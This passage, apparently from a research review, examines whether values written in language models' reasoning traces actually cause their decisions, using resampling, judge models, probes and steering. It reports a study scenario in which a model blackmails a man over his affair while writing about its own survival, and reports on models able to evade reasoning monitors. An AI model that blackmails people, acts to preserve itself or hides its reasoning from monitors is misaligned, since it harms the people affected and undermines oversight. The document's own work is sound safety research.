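A value that appears more than once in the reasoning is harder to test. Suppose the model mentions the friend's dignity in steps 3 and 5 and recommends a private talk 80% of the time. Removing step 3 might lower that rate to 79%, and removing step 5 might lower it to 78%, because the remaining step still mentions the friend's dignity. If removing both lowers it to 55%, the value affects the recommendation even though removing either step alone has little effect.

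*Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this by removing an idea and resampling repeatedly until it stops coming back. The study used a scenario in which a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. Some traces included sentences about the model's own survival. These stopped reappearing after one to four rounds of removal, and their effect on the decision to blackmail was tiny, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

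The study suggests that the sentences about survival are rationalisations rather than causes of the decision. Its results are good evidence that writing those sentences made little difference, but weaker evidence that self-preservation played no part, because the situation that prompted the sentences remains after they are deleted from the trace. If the scenario threatens the model, the model can respond to the threat without writing about it.

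Testing every sentence also takes a lot of compute. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so at 100 continuations per sentence, one trace takes about 14,400 continuations. It would be more practical to test only the steps that invoke the values of interest, on a sample of questions.

### Judging importance from the text

If an annotator could tell which steps mattered by reading a trace, it would take much less work than measuring each step's effect. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared language models' judgements of which steps mattered with the steps' measured effects. They generated 50 continuations from each point in a trace and calculated how much each step changed the chance of reaching the original answer. Unlike KL divergence, this measure shows whether a step moves the model towards that answer or away from it.

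Two steps from one maths trace show why it is difficult to tell from the text whether a step influences the answer. In both, the model suspects a mistake and decides to check its work. One step had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Important steps were also rare, with only 1.8% of steps in the main test clearly changing the chance by more than ten percentage points. The best judge without special training did better than a baseline that reflects only how common such steps are, but it scored only a ninth of the achievable ceiling, which is below a perfect score because the measured effects are noisy. On a separate set of problems, the judge reached a sixth of the ceiling. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half the ceiling on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% of it on traces that ended in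 a right one.

The judges were all Qwen models, and the best had 27 billion parameters, so a more capable model might do better. The tests also used maths problems rather than advice, where the important steps might be easier or harder to spot. Still, the results are a good reason not to ask an annotator which value was decisive. They also show a limit of value profiles, which count every step equally even if only a few affect the answer.

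The measure uses the model's original answer as its target, so it works even when no correct answer exists. Du and colleagues also applied it to a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 moral conflicts whose author most people thought was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of reasoning traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely verdict. When the prompt hinted that the author wasn't in the wrong, this fell to 15%, and the share of verdicts agreeing with the hint rose from 37% to 95%. The hint had apparently settled most verdicts before the reasoning began.

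The same could happen when a user mentions a personal detail before asking a question. In the example about the neighbour's adopted children, the new reasons may have led to the new verdict. Alternatively, the remark about the user's looks may have changed the verdict directly, and the model may then have written reasons to fit it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by swapping the traces. They would take a trace written with the remark, remove any mention of the user's looks, and have the model give a verdict on the question without the remark. They would also do the reverse. The results might look like this (again with invented numbers):

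| Question | Trace | Verdicts that the user was wrong to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Without the remark | Written without it | 80% |
| Without the remark | Written with it | 45% |
| With the remark | Written without it | 75% |
| With the remark | Written with it | 40% |

Here, changing the trace lowers the figure by 35 points and adding the remark lowers it by 5, so most of the effect passes through the written reasoning. If the figures in the two middle rows were swapped, the trace would have little influence, and the change in its values would mostly be a side effect.

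### Evidence from inside the model

A model represents the text it reads and writes as long lists of numbers called *activations*, which it recalculates at each of its layers. A *probe* is a simple formula trained to predict a label from these numbers. Fan Huang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of two open-weight models at the end of each step to predict their annotator's scores for the five ethical theories at that step.

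The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 for Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 of 81 for Qwen2.5-72B. At those layers, the KL divergence between predicted and actual scores was 22.2% lower for Llama and 16.8% lower for Qwen than with a baseline that uses only the step's position in the trace. The activations therefore contain some information about the theory labels that the step's position doesn't, but about four fifths of the baseline's divergence remains.

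A probe trained on an annotator's labels can't show that the labels are right. If the annotator gives utilitarian points to every step that contains the word "benefit", the probe can learn to detect that word. At the end of a step, the model has just written the text that the annotator reads, so its activations very likely contain information that helps predict the label. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses this information when it decides. Probing the activations before the step, or comparing the probe with a simple classifier that sees only the words, would at least show whether the activations contain useful information beyond the text.

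Testing whether the information matters requires changing it. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. For the direction, Fan Huang and colleagues used the average difference between traces that keep to one theory and traces that switch. Before steering, the consistent traces were more accurate by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. Steering increased this accuracy gap to 4.0 points in Qwen but changed it to −0.2 in Llama.

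These changes are probably too small to interpret. Each model had about 200 consistent and 300 switching traces, so each difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The researchers note that they steered compressed versions of the models but measured the starting point on uncompressed ones, so compression could account for some of the change. The accuracy comparison also needs reference answers. The researchers also report reductions in switching of up to 6.7% in Llama and 8.9% in Qwen, based on applying probes to altered activations. The models generated no text in that test, and the researchers call the figures upper bounds.

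Their persuasion experiment didn't need correct answers. They took 20 consistent and 20 switching traces and challenged each with three kinds of argument, then recorded whether the model said it had changed its judgement:

| Argument | Consistent traces | Switching traces |
|---|---|---|
| A new account of the consequences | 40% | 80% |
| An appeal to authority | 95% | 100% |
| Emotional manipulation | 70% | 85% |
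| All three | 68.3% | 88.3% |

Overall, models changed their judgement 1.29 times as often when their traces switched between theories (p = 0.015). This links the labels to later behaviour that the annotator didn't label. But most of the effect comes from one kind of argument, and the p-value matches a test that treats all 120 results as independent, although each trace supplied three of them. The result is therefore less certain than it appears. Models may also switch theories more often on finely balanced questions, where a new argument would more easily change their judgement. Switching would then indicate a difficult question rather than make models easier to persuade.

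In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested values more directly. They studied ten values, including equality, curiosity and patriotism, in six open-weight models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes on abstract descriptions of each value, using relevance scores from GPT-4o. The probes also responded to the reasoning behind decisions and to stories about the same value. One story, about children who spend hours deciphering a diary they find in an attic, never used the word "curiosity".

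The researchers then steered the models along the probes' directions. This changed whether the models judged a story relevant to a value and which of two actions they chose. For example, a model steered towards curiosity should become more likely to choose searching for treasure over going home. Steering didn't noticeably change whether the models judged an abstract description relevant to the value. The researchers suggest that abstract values act as stable "anchors" in the models.

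A simpler explanation is that the researchers removed stories and decisions on which a model already had a strong view, but kept such cases among the abstract descriptions. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of the answer "relevant" by 2.7. A probability of 50% then rises to 73%, but one of 99% rises only to 99.6%, and one of 1% rises to 2.7%. If half the descriptions start at 99% and half at 1%, the average rises by only about one point. Steering would therefore seem to work on stories and fail on descriptions, even if it affected the model in the same way in both. The researchers observe that steering mainly affects intermediate cases, and mention the resistance of strong views to steering as a possible reason for the result.

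The effect of steering on decisions is evidence that something in the activations related to a value can influence a choice. It doesn't show that the values in a written trace influence choices, because the researchers steered the models while they read the scenario and then recorded their choices. It also doesn't show that a model holds the value. A model needs some representation of patriotism to recognise it in a story, but it can recognise patriotism without being patriotic, as a historian can. To show that a model values equality, researchers would have to find that it gives weight to equality without steering, across different kinds of question, and when another option is easier or more popular.

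### Access to informative traces

How much a trace reveals can also change from one model to the next. In a September 2026 safety overview of its new model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade them. OpenAI had seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and said that keeping traces informative enough to monitor was a core goal of its research.

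OpenAI's model card for Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that a measure of controllability rose from 16.1% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 60.9% for Astra. Forkast presents the rise as an improvement, but a model that can more easily shape its reasoning on request may also be better at writing reasoning that misleads a reader.

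These evaluations are about detecting unwanted behaviour, not about whether the values in a trace guided a piece of advice. A trace could reveal a plan to break a rule and still explain poorly why the model recommended a private talk. But if newer models' traces reveal less about their behaviour, faithfulness results from older models may not apply to them, so researchers need to repeat the tests on each new model.

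Outside researchers often can't replace a step in a closed model's reasoning, because they need the full trace and a way to make the model continue from an edited version. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models and obtained the full reasoning text from DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 but only summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic.
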